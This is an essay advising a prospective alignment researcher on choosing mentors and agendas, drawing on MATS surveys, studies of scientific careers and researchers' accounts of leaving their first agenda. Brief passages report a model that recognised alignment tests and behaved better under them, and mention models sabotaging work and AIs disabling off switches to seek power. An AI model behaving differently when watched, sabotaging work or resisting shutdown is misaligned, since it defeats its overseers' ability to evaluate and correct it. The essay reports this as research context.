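MATS has 631 alumni, and it reports that 75 percent of those from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In the 2024 survey, a similar share of respondents, 78 percent, were working on alignment for an employer or independently, but that figure rests on weaker data because only 46 percent of alumni replied. The share among all alumni could have been from 36 to 90 percent, depending on what the others were doing.

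Many fellows would have tried to enter the field without MATS. In winter 2023–24, 24 percent told Rocket and colleagues that they would otherwise most likely have done independent alignment research with no mentor. For them, MATS may have affected how they learned more than whether they stayed in the field.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 82 percent called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. One alum had benefited most from "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is the benefit promised by advisers who recommend joining one agenda. Another had benefited most from gaining a better picture of the field through seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties, which is what advisers who recommend surveying the field first promise.

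A 2025 MATS survey drew 123 replies, mostly from engaged and successful alumni. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 named professional connections, and 21 named a reference from their mentor. Anyone who relies on that reference has a practical reason to apply for jobs close to the mentor's agenda, where the mentor's recommendation counts most.

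None of these surveys reports how many fellows stay in their first mentor's agenda. Individual stories suggest some do. According to MATS, Nanda mentored Joseph Bloom, who now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that works partly on interpretability. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. But MATS chooses which careers to feature on its website, and a person who stays may have picked the right agenda to begin with.

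MATS could separate these explanations with data it already has. Suppose 20 fellows ranked the same interpretability stream first, and ten of them joined control streams instead. If most of those ten were still working on control two years later, the placement had probably mattered more than their original interest. If most had returned to interpretability, their first mentor had influenced them less. The two groups would not be perfectly comparable, because mentors choose whom to accept, but MATS could make them more comparable by looking at fellows who narrowly missed their first choice.

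## What studies of scientists show about mentors and independence

MATS is too young for its records to show how a first mentor affects a whole career. Older sciences have decades of records of who supervised whom, who published what and who won prizes. Researchers have used these records to study whether a good mentor helps, and whether a protégé does better by staying close to the mentor's work or moving away from it.

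### How a mentor could leave a lasting mark

The idea of imprinting comes from baby ducks, which learn early in life to follow their mother. Tilcsik explains in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?* that workplace researchers borrowed the idea of a sensitive period, not the idea of following a leader. They use "imprinting" to mean an influence that someone absorbs during a short, unusually receptive period and that persists after their circumstances change. If Ruth still judges results by her mentor's standards five years after a fellowship, on a team with different standards, that is imprinting, whereas using her mentor's software only during the fellowship is ordinary influence.

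A mentor could do this to a scientist in several ways. After a few months on detectors, Ruth will know which questions about them are still open, so another project on the same topic will be the easiest to start. She will have code for reading a model's internal states and may look for problems it can solve. She may also pick up her mentor's view that a definition without an experiment is unfinished. And most of the people who could hire her or write papers with her will know her through her mentor, which could keep her on the agenda even after she has stopped believing in it.

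It is hard to prove that a mentor caused any of this, because people choose mentors who already resemble them. But *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) points out that people usually match on only the few traits that matter most for the relationship. A biology student chooses an adviser for the science and gets the adviser's attitude to business as well. In the study, young biomedical scientists tended to take up patenting if their advisers patented. Similarly, Ruth might choose a mentor for interpretability and pick up the mentor's opinion of AI companies, which she didn't consider when she ranked streams.

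An experiment outside science gives clearer evidence of causation. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class to mentors who either were or were not entrepreneurs. Students whose mentors were entrepreneurs were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs. This fits the idea that mentors most influence people who, like Ruth, have seen little of a field.

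Scientists also seem to carry over how their first group worked. According to *Gender and racial diversity socialization in science*, 49 percent of men who trained in groups with a high share of women later had a high share of women among their own advisees, compared with 35 percent of other men. But some may have joined those groups because they already liked working with women.

### Students of future prizewinners

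*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) covers 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. Well-known mentors attract promising students, so a student's success may reflect talent rather than mentoring. Randomly assigning students to mentors would separate the two, but it could harm the students' careers.

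Ma and colleagues matched mentors on 11 attributes, including field, citations, number of students and university rank, from their first publications until one mentor in each group won a scientific prize. Before the prize, students would have seen little difference between these mentors, although the future winner presumably already knew how to do prizewinning work. They then compared students who had graduated under future winners before the prize with the students of the other mentors.

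They summarize the difference in success as two- to fourfold, but the estimate depends heavily on what they take into account.

| Outcome for the protégé | Ratio in the raw data | Ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and was among the top 25% most cited in the field | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The controls include the protégé's own citations, which a good mentor could raise, so the second column may omit part of mentors' effect. The figures in both columns would be too high if students had noticed something about the future winners that the 11 attributes did not cover.

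The two groups of students seem to have started out about equally able. They got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and the researchers found no significant difference in IQ in a sample with scores. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future winners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the others, but then they moved ahead. In *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (Kellogg Insight, 2020), Brian Uzzi suggested that scientists need time to see the value of more controversial work.

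Ma and colleagues think the future prizewinners passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem, frame a question and present a result, much like what Polanyi thought apprentices learn by watching a master. But the study did not measure tacit knowledge, and contacts probably explain part of the difference. Members of the National Academy elect new members, and in the study's regressions, protégés whose mentors were members had about twice the odds of being elected. That association was stronger than the one for having a future prizewinner as a mentor.

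Protégés succeeded most when they worked on topics their mentors had not studied and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. Mentors may not expect this. Ma and colleagues cite an older study that asked 62 highly productive mentors about their most successful protégés. The mentors overwhelmingly named people whose careers were nearly identical to their own. If alignment mentors think the same way, a fellow who has started to question her mentor's agenda may get a weaker reference than her work deserves.

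The result about joint papers may partly reflect career length. Suppose two students each write eight papers with their adviser. One writes eight more and leaves science, so half of that student's papers are with the adviser. The other writes 152 more over a long career, which brings the share down to 5 percent. The longer career makes the second student far more likely to win a prize, even though both wrote the same number of papers with their adviser. The controls for citations and number of coauthors probably remove some but not all of this effect. Someone with a long career also has more time to move to new topics.

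### Learning from two different mentors

A researcher can also become more independent by training under a second mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor as doctoral students and another as postdocs. For each trainee and the two mentors, they estimated how similar each person's work was to that of the other two by comparing the wording of abstracts, excluding papers they had written together. Sixty percent of the trainees did not continue in academic research, which the study defined as later training at least one other person.

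Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors worked on different things, and also if their own work resembled that of both mentors. Liénard and colleagues conclude that successful trainees combine what they learn from each. A neuroscientist might learn to record from brain cells in one laboratory and to build statistical models in another, then model the recordings.

Liénard and colleagues checked whether these trainees had moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving subfield, and found no sign of either. They could not separate the benefit of two unlike mentors' ideas from the benefit of having two sets of contacts. The mentors' records of training people predicted success better than any of the comparisons of abstracts. A trainee's odds of continuing were about 9 percent higher for each additional person their postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

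Ruth could try something similar with two fellowships. She could learn to build detectors in an interpretability stream, then join a control stream and test whether the detectors catch a model that is sabotaging its work. The study gives her less reason to expect a benefit from two unconnected placements.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, describe having diverse supervisors as a gamble. They used records of 95,502 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry who earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000, and measured success by how many doctoral students each later supervised. Scientists with more than one supervisor did better on average, possibly because stronger students attract more supervisors.

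To test diversity, Wuestman and colleagues used only the 9,296 scientists with two supervisors. They traced each supervisor's own supervisors back through the records and counted the steps between the two through their nearest common academic ancestor. The diversity score is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of steps. It is 0 if one supervisor trained the other, 0.5 if the same person trained both, and 1 if they have no common ancestor on record.

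Going from the lowest score to the highest raised the expected number of later students by about 7 percent among people in a position to supervise, but it also raised the odds of never supervising anyone by about 13 percent. If 60 percent of scientists with closely related supervisors never supervised a student, the figure for those with unrelated supervisors would be about 63 percent, and the rest would have slightly more students each. The average over all scientists would barely change.

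These effects are small, and academic ancestry is a crude measure of how differently two people think. Two former students of the same adviser may think very differently by the time they supervise someone together. Liénard and colleagues found that a similar measure of distance between mentors did not help predict who would continue. The comparisons of abstracts are better evidence that combining different mentors helps.

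### Staying close early and moving away later

*Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues, seems to conflict with the advice to leave a mentor's topic. They studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who had trained with 5,632 advisers in the United States between 1985 and 2009 and then started their own laboratories. Over their first ten years of independence, scientists whose research overlapped more with that of their adviser published more papers, received more citations, and were more likely to win an R01, the main grant for independent research projects from the US National Institutes of Health.

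Ding and colleagues considered that a scientist whose work overlaps with an adviser's may make better use of the adviser's tacit knowledge or benefit from the adviser's reputation. But reviewers may doubt that the scientist is independent, and the two could end up competing. After comparing fields of different maturity and advisers of different status, they concluded that tacit knowledge probably explained most of the benefit. They found only suggestive evidence about when competition or a lack of independence becomes a problem. They also found no sign that overlap made a scientist's early papers less disruptive, meaning less likely to change the direction of later research.

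Grant committees may find it easier to trust someone who continues a known line of work, so some of this success may reflect reviewers' caution. The study also includes only people who got their own laboratories, so it would leave out any students who stayed so close to their advisers' research that no university would hire them.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, studied much longer careers in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. In evolutionary biology, exaptation is when a feature that evolved for one use takes on another. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. The researchers suggest that protégés do something similar when they learn skills on a mentor's topics and later apply them to their own.

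The researchers grouped papers into one topic if later papers tended to cite them together. They divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, where the mentor published most, and secondary ones. About 37 percent of protégés had more impact than their mentor on the mentor's secondary topics but not on the primary ones. The reverse was true of only about 1 percent. The most-cited fifth of protégés usually combined some of their mentor's topics with new ones. Working only on new topics was the rarest strategy overall, and slightly rarer in this group.

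In chemistry, neuroscience and physics, protégés received the most citations over their careers when their work differed moderately from their mentor's. In chemistry and neuroscience, those who wrote more papers with their mentor in their first five years did better in the long run, but those who kept doing so after that did worse. In physics, even early joint papers were associated with fewer citations. Sharing collaborators with the mentor was associated with more citations in all three fields, so protégés seem to benefit from keeping a mentor's contacts after they leave the mentor's topic.

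These results make it plausible that overlap helps early and hurts later, but neither study shows the reversal directly. Ding and colleagues followed scientists for only ten years of independence, while Xing and colleagues limited their main regressions to careers of at least 30 years. *Exaptation* is also not fully independent of the study of prizewinning mentors, since Yifang Ma worked on both. To show the reversal directly, researchers would have to follow one group from their first papers onward and include everyone who left.

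"Early" also means something different in biomedicine, where the scientists in the overlap study had already finished a doctorate, and usually a postdoc, before their ten years began. Even the students of future prizewinners needed about a decade to overtake the others. If Ruth has only 36 months, that benefit would come too late for her. Careers in alignment probably move faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

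### Why leaving may not cause success

The protégés who leave their mentor's topic may simply be the most able. Imagine 1,000 protégés, of whom 200 are exceptional. An exceptional protégé has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize, whatever the topic, and everyone else has a 1 percent chance. Suppose 100 of the exceptional protégés leave their mentor's topic because they have ideas of their own, and 100 of the other 800 also leave.

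| | Exceptional | Others | Expected prizes | Share who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the mentor's topic | 100 | 100 | 11 | 5.5% |
| Stayed | 100 | 700 | 17 | 2.1% |

Protégés who left their mentors' topics could win prizes about two and a half times as often even if leaving made no difference to anyone's chances. Ma and colleagues matched the mentors, but the protégés still decided for themselves whether to change topics. Controls for citations and university rank would account for some differences in ability, but probably not for whether someone already had a good idea to pursue.

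Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't count the people who tried to become independent and then left academia. If nine people leave their mentor's topic and only one lasts 30 years in academia, a study of long careers will include only that one. Xing and colleagues also cite research linking topic switching to lower impact.

The measures of success also make the results hard to apply to alignment. A paper can be widely cited because many people are working on the same mistaken idea. Someone who published several small refinements to sparse autoencoders before Nanda called them a fad could have built an impressive record. The number of people a mentor trains is even weaker evidence that their ideas are right. A mentor who taught a worthless agenda to 20 people, each of whom taught it to others, would look extremely successful in the studies by Liénard and Wuestman.

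Chemists, physicists and biologists also have settled methods. A chemist who leaves an adviser's topic can keep using accepted ways of measuring a reaction, and other chemists can tell whether the new work is sound. Someone who moves from interpretability to agent foundations can reuse fewer methods and has no agreed standard for judging whether work there is succeeding. The move may therefore be harder than it would be in chemistry. It may also matter more if most alignment agendas are worthless, as in Nanda's toy example.

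*Exaptation* could count as few as ten papers as a topic if other papers tended to cite them together. By that standard, Ruth might change topics by moving from detectors to sparse autoencoders and still be working on interpretability, perhaps without ever having questioned whether it will make AI safer. The finding that scientists do well after changing topics is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone gives up a mentor's whole frame.

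### Choosing a mentor she can leave

None of these studies compares people who trained with a mentor to people who worked alone, or people who surveyed their field first to those who did not. They do support training under a good mentor and then leaving the mentor's topic, a sequence that neither side's simplest advice recommends. Simple mentor-first advice covers joining an agenda but not leaving it. Simple survey-first advice would have Ruth put most of her effort into choosing the right agenda before she joins one. If she expects to move on, her mentor's topic matters somewhat less, and the mentor's skill and willingness to let her leave matter more.

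But the topic would still matter if her time were short, or if she kept her mentor's way of framing problems after she left. To make leaving easier, she could look for a question that interests her mentor but that the mentor has little time for, such as how to use detectors in control research. She would still get useful corrections and have more room to do something new.

When Ruth asks a mentor's former fellows about meetings and feedback, she could also ask what they work on now and who chose it. If all of them still work on the mentor's main questions, she should ask whether any have tried to leave, and whether the mentor wrote them a reference when they did.

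## What studies of scientists show about exploring and specializing

Ruth will have to decide how many topics to try before she settles on one, whoever her mentor is. Researchers have used publication records, prize lists and university files to study whether people who explore widely at first do better than people who specialize early. Some results favor exploring and others favor specializing, but they conflict less than they seem to because nearly every study defines exploring differently.

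### Exploring and then focusing

Scientists, artists and film directors often produce their best work in a short burst called a hot streak. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examines what comes before a hot streak in the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 directors and 20,040 scientists. It measures success by auction prices, IMDb film ratings, and the citations a paper received within ten years.

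They treated a scientist's papers as one topic if the papers tended to cite the same work. They then measured how evenly each scientist's papers covered different topics, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers. Someone who writes six papers scores 0 if all are on one topic, 0.39 if they are split evenly between two, and 1 if each is on a different topic.

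Scores tended to be unusually high before a hot streak and unusually low during it. John Fenn scored 0.55 while he worked on many different topics. His score fell to 0.25 when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, a way of giving large molecules an electric charge so that instruments can weigh them. He won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2002.

For scientists, a hot streak was 19.2 percent more likely to begin at a shift from varied to focused work than at a random point in a career. If the usual chance were 10 percent, the chance at such a shift would be about 12 percent. Streaks were less likely than usual when scientists did varied work without focusing afterward, or focused without doing varied work first.

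However, a scientist who happens on a very good topic will naturally keep working on it, so the discovery could explain both the focus and the streak. Ruth would not necessarily get the same result by trying several topics for six months and then making herself stop. The scientists did seem to choose with some care, since the topic they settled on was less likely to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had tried.

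A study of physicists seems to point the other way. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), by Zeng, Shen and colleagues, examined 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. It measured how often each physicist changed topics from one paper to the next. The most productive tenth switched less often than average in their first 12 years and more often after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less often than average throughout their careers.

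But these two studies can describe the same career very differently. Suppose two physicists each write two papers on each of three topics, A, B and C. One writes them in the order AABBCC and changes topic twice. The other writes them in the order ABCABC and changes topic five times. Both have an entropy of 0.61, so Liu and colleagues would call them equally exploratory, but Zeng and colleagues would record more switches for the second. A physicist who tried topics one at a time and then settled could fit the successful pattern in both studies. This gives Ruth a mild reason to study agendas one after another instead of moving among all six every week.

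The link between switching and citations is also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues suggest that scientists who switch often may attract fewer citations because they don't look like leaders in any one area. But *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) calls the findings contradictory. It cites one study that associated switching with much higher average citations, and another that linked it to more novel and disruptive work.

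The hot-streak study and the study of physicists, like the study of long careers by Xing and colleagues, leave out most people who tried research. The 3,420 physicists are about 1.4 percent of those in the records, although the results were similar for a larger group with at least 20 papers. The scientists in the hot-streak study had published at least 20 papers over careers of at least ten years.

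### Comparing the best with the next best

The boldest claims for early breadth come from research on top performers. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 datasets on 34,839 leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and compared the world's best with people who peaked just below them. In their early years, the best had typically practiced their own discipline less and other disciplines more, and had progressed more slowly.

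One dataset in the review compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had more experience of other disciplines and professions, were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, and took longer to become professors. Another dataset compares the number of professions and hobbies outside science among 510 laureates and 2,900 scientists honored by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences. The review also uses a dataset from Liu and colleagues, so it is not independent support for their result.

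None of this shows that the laureates compared rival research programs before joining one. The breadth these datasets record is more like Ruth's years as a software engineer than 12 weeks of reading about alignment.

The comparison also includes only people who had already succeeded. Suppose 1,000 students start broad and 1,000 start narrow. Fifty of the broad starters and 100 of the narrow starters eventually win a major prize, and five of the winners in each group win Nobels. The broad starters are half as likely to win a major prize, and both groups have the same 0.5 percent chance of a Nobel. Among prizewinners, however, 10 percent of the broad starters and 5 percent of the narrow starters are laureates, so a study of prizewinners alone would seem to show that breadth doubles the chance of a Nobel.

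Güllich and colleagues point out that the pattern is different among young people and performers who are good but not outstanding, where those who practice one discipline more tend to do better. The odds of reaching senior international championships are also about 49 times as high for athletes who reach junior ones as for other young athletes. Ruth is trying to become a competent researcher, so the evidence on people below the top is probably more relevant to her. A funder who hopes that one newcomer in a thousand will find a new approach might reasonably care more about the laureates.

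### Choosing late and moving late

Students who choose a broad education may differ from other students in unrecorded ways. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) largely avoided this problem by comparing the English and Scottish university systems. In England, students apply to study one subject while still at school and take few courses outside it. In Scotland, they usually enter a broad faculty and study several subjects for two years before choosing one. The two systems diverged for historical reasons, and their graduates look for work in much the same labor market.

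Malamud compared how often English and Scottish students who graduated in 1980 took jobs unrelated to their degrees. About 42 percent of Scottish graduates did, which the preferred estimate puts at about 6 percentage points less than English graduates. A course teaches students skills and also shows them whether the subject suits them. If the skills mattered most, Scottish graduates should have left their subjects more often than English graduates, since they had less specialized training to lose.

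Students who cross the border for university may be less sure what they want to study, so Malamud based this estimate on where people had lived before university. As a check, he also compared England with Wales, where students specialize just as early, and found no significant difference. About 18 percent of Scottish students changed their main subject at university, compared with 7 percent in England, so Scottish students were not simply reluctant to change their minds. They changed direction earlier, before they had put years into one subject.

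Of these studies, Malamud's comes closest to measuring the effect of surveying a field first, because the students were taking courses rather than publishing research. But they had two years, and they were mostly learning what they liked and were good at. Knowing this about herself would help Ruth judge her fit for an agenda, but it would do little to help her judge whether the agenda could make AI safer.

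Malamud's *Breadth vs. Depth* found that graduates who took jobs unrelated to what they had studied earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and caught up after several years. With only 36 months, Ruth might not have time to catch up.

Established researchers are also at a disadvantage when they move to a new area. Hill and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, found that the further a new piece of work departed from its author's earlier research, the less impact it tended to have. They call this the pivot penalty, and they found support for the explanation that researchers leave behind expertise, a reputation and professional contacts. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting, and thought the timing of rewards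 might explain some of the penalty.

Even newcomers, who have little reputation to lose, may be at a disadvantage when they change subjects. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at one large public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different subject from their last degree. About 15 percent of all applications succeeded. After the researchers accounted for grades and other characteristics, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, about the same reduction as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower.

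Students who changed subjects also took longer to graduate. At any given time, their graduation rate was 10.7 percent lower than that of students who stayed. For example, if 20 percent of the students who stayed would finish in a certain year, about 18 percent of those who moved would. The two groups published about the same amount and received about as many citations. Those who moved were also no more likely to be among the most cited, so the study found no sign that moving early offers a small chance of a large reward.

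These setbacks strengthen the case for looking around before committing, since a person who chooses well at first is less likely to need a disruptive move later. But the setback depends on the size of the move. Ruth has already left ordinary software engineering, and that will set her back whichever agenda she joins. A later move from interpretability to control would probably set her back much less than a move to agent foundations.

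In Xiang and colleagues' study, the admission penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a reference from someone who had published in their new subject, though the main estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Employers in alignment also rely heavily on references. Before changing agendas, Ruth could do a small project with someone who works on the new one and could vouch for her.

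### Fields that move at different speeds

Breadth may help more in some fields than in others. Soviet mathematicians made major advances in certain subfields, but their government kept most of the work from foreigners. As the Soviet system collapsed, a large body of results became available almost at once. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Then a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

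Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili used this sudden release of knowledge in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019) to compare specialists with generalists among 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields during the 1980s. Generalists had spread their papers about as widely as an even split between two subfields, or more widely.

After 1989, specialists produced about 22 percent less than generalists in the subfields that the Soviet work affected least, counting both papers and citations and adjusting for earlier differences. In the fast-moving subfields that it affected most, the ratio of specialists' output to generalists' was about 83 percent higher, so specialists produced about 43 percent more than generalists (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43).

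Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists could absorb the new results more quickly and see which gaps they filled. Specialists in the fast-moving subfields also attracted more collaborators. The pattern held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain it.

Alignment research is also changing quickly, which seems to favor specializing. But every specialist in the study had published at least four papers before the Soviet results arrived. Ruth would have to become a specialist before she could benefit in the same way, and the study doesn't show how to choose a specialty.

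The Soviet results also added to mathematics without making people doubt what they were studying. A specialist in Fourier analysis gained new theorems and could check their proofs by familiar standards. In alignment, new evidence may persuade researchers that a whole line of work was a mistake, which would make a specialist's deeper knowledge of it much less useful.

Agendas also move at different speeds. A new language model gives interpretability researchers more to study within days, while a definition of agency may stay unsettled for years. If the result from mathematics applies here, Ruth would gain more by specializing if she worked in interpretability, but in agent foundations she might gain more by borrowing ideas from economics, biology or another field.

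### Reading leaves little trace

Suppose Ruth spends 12 weeks reading up on six agendas, joins an interpretability stream, and publishes only on detectors for the next three years. Her survey would not show up in most of these studies.

| Study | What it counts as exploring | How Ruth would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Publishing on varied topics | Focused, with no earlier exploration |
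| Zeng and colleagues | Changing topic between papers | Almost never switches |
| Teodoridis and colleagues | Publishing in several subfields | A specialist |
| Güllich and colleagues | Experience in other disciplines and professions | Broad, because of her years in software |
| Malamud | Taking courses in several subjects | Specialized late |

If another newcomer published the same papers as Ruth without surveying the field first, the two would look identical in the first three rows. These studies therefore don't show whether reading first would help her, and their evidence for specializing is not evidence against a survey.

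A scientist who publishes on three topics learns how often their experiments fail on each, and keeps the code, results and collaborators. Someone who reads about topics instead can cover more of them in the same time, but learns what other people think they have found. The hot-streak study therefore supports doing small projects on several agendas more than it supports working through a reading list.

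The timescales are also very different. Liu and colleagues measured scientists' exploration over two-year periods. Scottish students took two years to choose a subject, and the world-class athletes in the review by Güllich and colleagues had typically spent nine years of their youth playing two other sports. Two years of exploring would take up two thirds of Ruth's 36 months. If she had only 12 months, she would run out of time before she began to specialize.

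Whether a few weeks could bring any of the same benefit depends on why exploring helps. Güllich and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. Another is that varied experience makes them better at learning later. If exploring helps by improving fit, Ruth could get a good part of the benefit quickly, because she will learn more about her fit in her first days with an agenda than in later ones. If it helps by improving later learning, she probably needs years of practice in different kinds of work, and 12 weeks of reading would help very little.

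She could get a little of both from the short projects in Nanda's plan by doing one in each of her two or three favorite agendas before choosing.

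## Alignment researchers who left their first agenda

Ruth could survey the field, do some small projects and rank the streams carefully, and still join an agenda she later stops believing in. Several alignment researchers have described this happening to them. Their accounts include details missing from publication records, such as how long they had doubts before acting on them.

### Nanda stops hoping for full understanding

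Neel Nanda got interested in interpretability because of Chris Olah's work on image models, which had shown that some neurons detect curves and others respond to anything connected with Donald Trump. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that it had seemed possible to find out what every neuron does and how they all fit together. He was encouraged early on when he studied a small model that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and discovered that it used an elegant method based on Fourier transforms.

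He knew the ambitious plan could easily fail, but thought success would matter enough to justify trying. He used to think interpretability had a small chance of being hugely important, and now thinks it has a good chance of being fairly important.

Sparse autoencoders had a lot to do with this. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on them, at first mainly trying to make them reconstruct a model's internal states more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after his team published its new approach, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. If Ruth cut the reconstruction error from 20 percent to 15, she still wouldn't know whether anyone could use the autoencoder to catch a model lying.

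Nanda and colleagues then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from an autoencoder's parts would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders helped researchers notice things they hadn't thought to look for. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better. The team doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without the practical tests.

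More capable models also gave researchers better things to study. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model never appeared to misbehave, because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers took the difference between its internal states on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from its internal states during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Nanda had already changed his mind by then, but he uses the case to argue that researchers can do useful work while understanding very little of what happens inside a model.

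The change took him about four years. He gave up hope of understanding a model well enough to rule out deception, but he kept most of what he had learned. His team still works with models' internal states, investigates odd behavior in depth, and tests several explanations before accepting one.

Nick Cammarata, who studied image models in the field's early days, came to believe, like many others, that networks run out of neurons and so pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. This idea, called superposition, was a major reason for building sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the evidence. In the last layer of the image model they had studied, almost no neurons made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret.

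Cammarata now wants to go back to studying neurons directly, and reports that most of them are understandable even in very large models. Nanda's team gave up on full understanding partly because of superposition, and Cammarata's report weakens that reason. Other obstacles remain, such as the long chains of reasoning and tool use in today's models.

Richard Ngo has objected to the pragmatic turn for a different reason. He thinks people who want to know in advance how their research will pay off tend to miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what theirs would lead to. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work.

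### Turner's comfortable theorems

Alex Turner chose his first agenda himself. He gave up computational chemistry during his PhD and found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety. From 2018 he studied impact measures, which penalize an AI for large side effects. His own measure penalized an AI for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. An AI that disabled its off switch could achieve much more, so the measure would penalize it. He also proved that, in many simple environments, an AI with almost any goal does best by keeping its options open, which he called seeking power.

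Turner absorbed a lot from the people around him, even though none of them had assigned his topic. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he writes that he wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano. When a comment by someone with high status confused him, he assumed he had misread it.

Turner had at least two chances to change direction sooner. In summer 2019, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. This made Turner uncomfortable, so he told himself that reading more papers would be more useful, and he kept proving theorems. In September 2021, he told Filan on the podcast AXRP that maximizing an objective seemed like the wrong frame for producing the kind of alignment people want. He kept working on his theorems, which were about maximizing objectives, until June 2022.

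In early 2022 a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, asked Turner why neuroscientists don't stimulate their own reward systems. Pope wanted AIs to behave the same way, and thought the answer might lead to a new approach to alignment. Within days Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right but hadn't let himself think so, because doing so seemed insufficiently skeptical. He gave the idea a 5 percent chance of leading directly and fairly soon to a solution, and decided that was worth the risk of looking silly. He and Pope developed the idea into shard theory.

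Turner concluded that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier". He also noticed he had become more pessimistic about other approaches, including his own impact measure, although shard theory gave him no specific objections to them. He suspected he had never had much hope for them and could admit it only once he had another reason to be hopeful. Ruth might find it just as hard to judge her agenda honestly while she has nothing else to work on. She might also judge it too harshly after finding something new.

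A reader who had also moved on from impact measures asked why Turner wished he had stopped studying power-seeking sooner. Turner answered that he couldn't imagine anyone later saying that alignment might not have been solved without that work. The reader could imagine it, because other researchers might build on Turner's theorems to design AI systems with no incentive to seek power. The reader had also often pointed DeepMind researchers to the theorems to explain why an AI might seek power.

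Turner worked on shard theory itself for less than a year, though he still thinks it is broadly right. By the end of 2022 he was tired of arguing about it online and wanted concrete results while AI was moving quickly, so he turned to experiments. He used the theory to decide what to look for inside a network that had learned to solve mazes, expecting to find several goals that depended on the situation. This work led him to steering vectors, the kind of tool Anthropic later used on Sonnet 4.5.

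### Kwa's year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 to work in a small team under Nate Soares, an experience he describes in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a written dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). The team set out to characterize the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which an AI's abilities spread to many new areas but its alignment doesn't keep up. They would look at a problem for a few days to a few months, decide it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it.

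Kwa had joined as a deliberate bet, because a teammate, Vivek Hebbar, had impressed him and he hoped that Soares understood dangers everyone else was neglecting. He thought the project would have made no sense without Soares, because the team would have been just another group of junior researchers.

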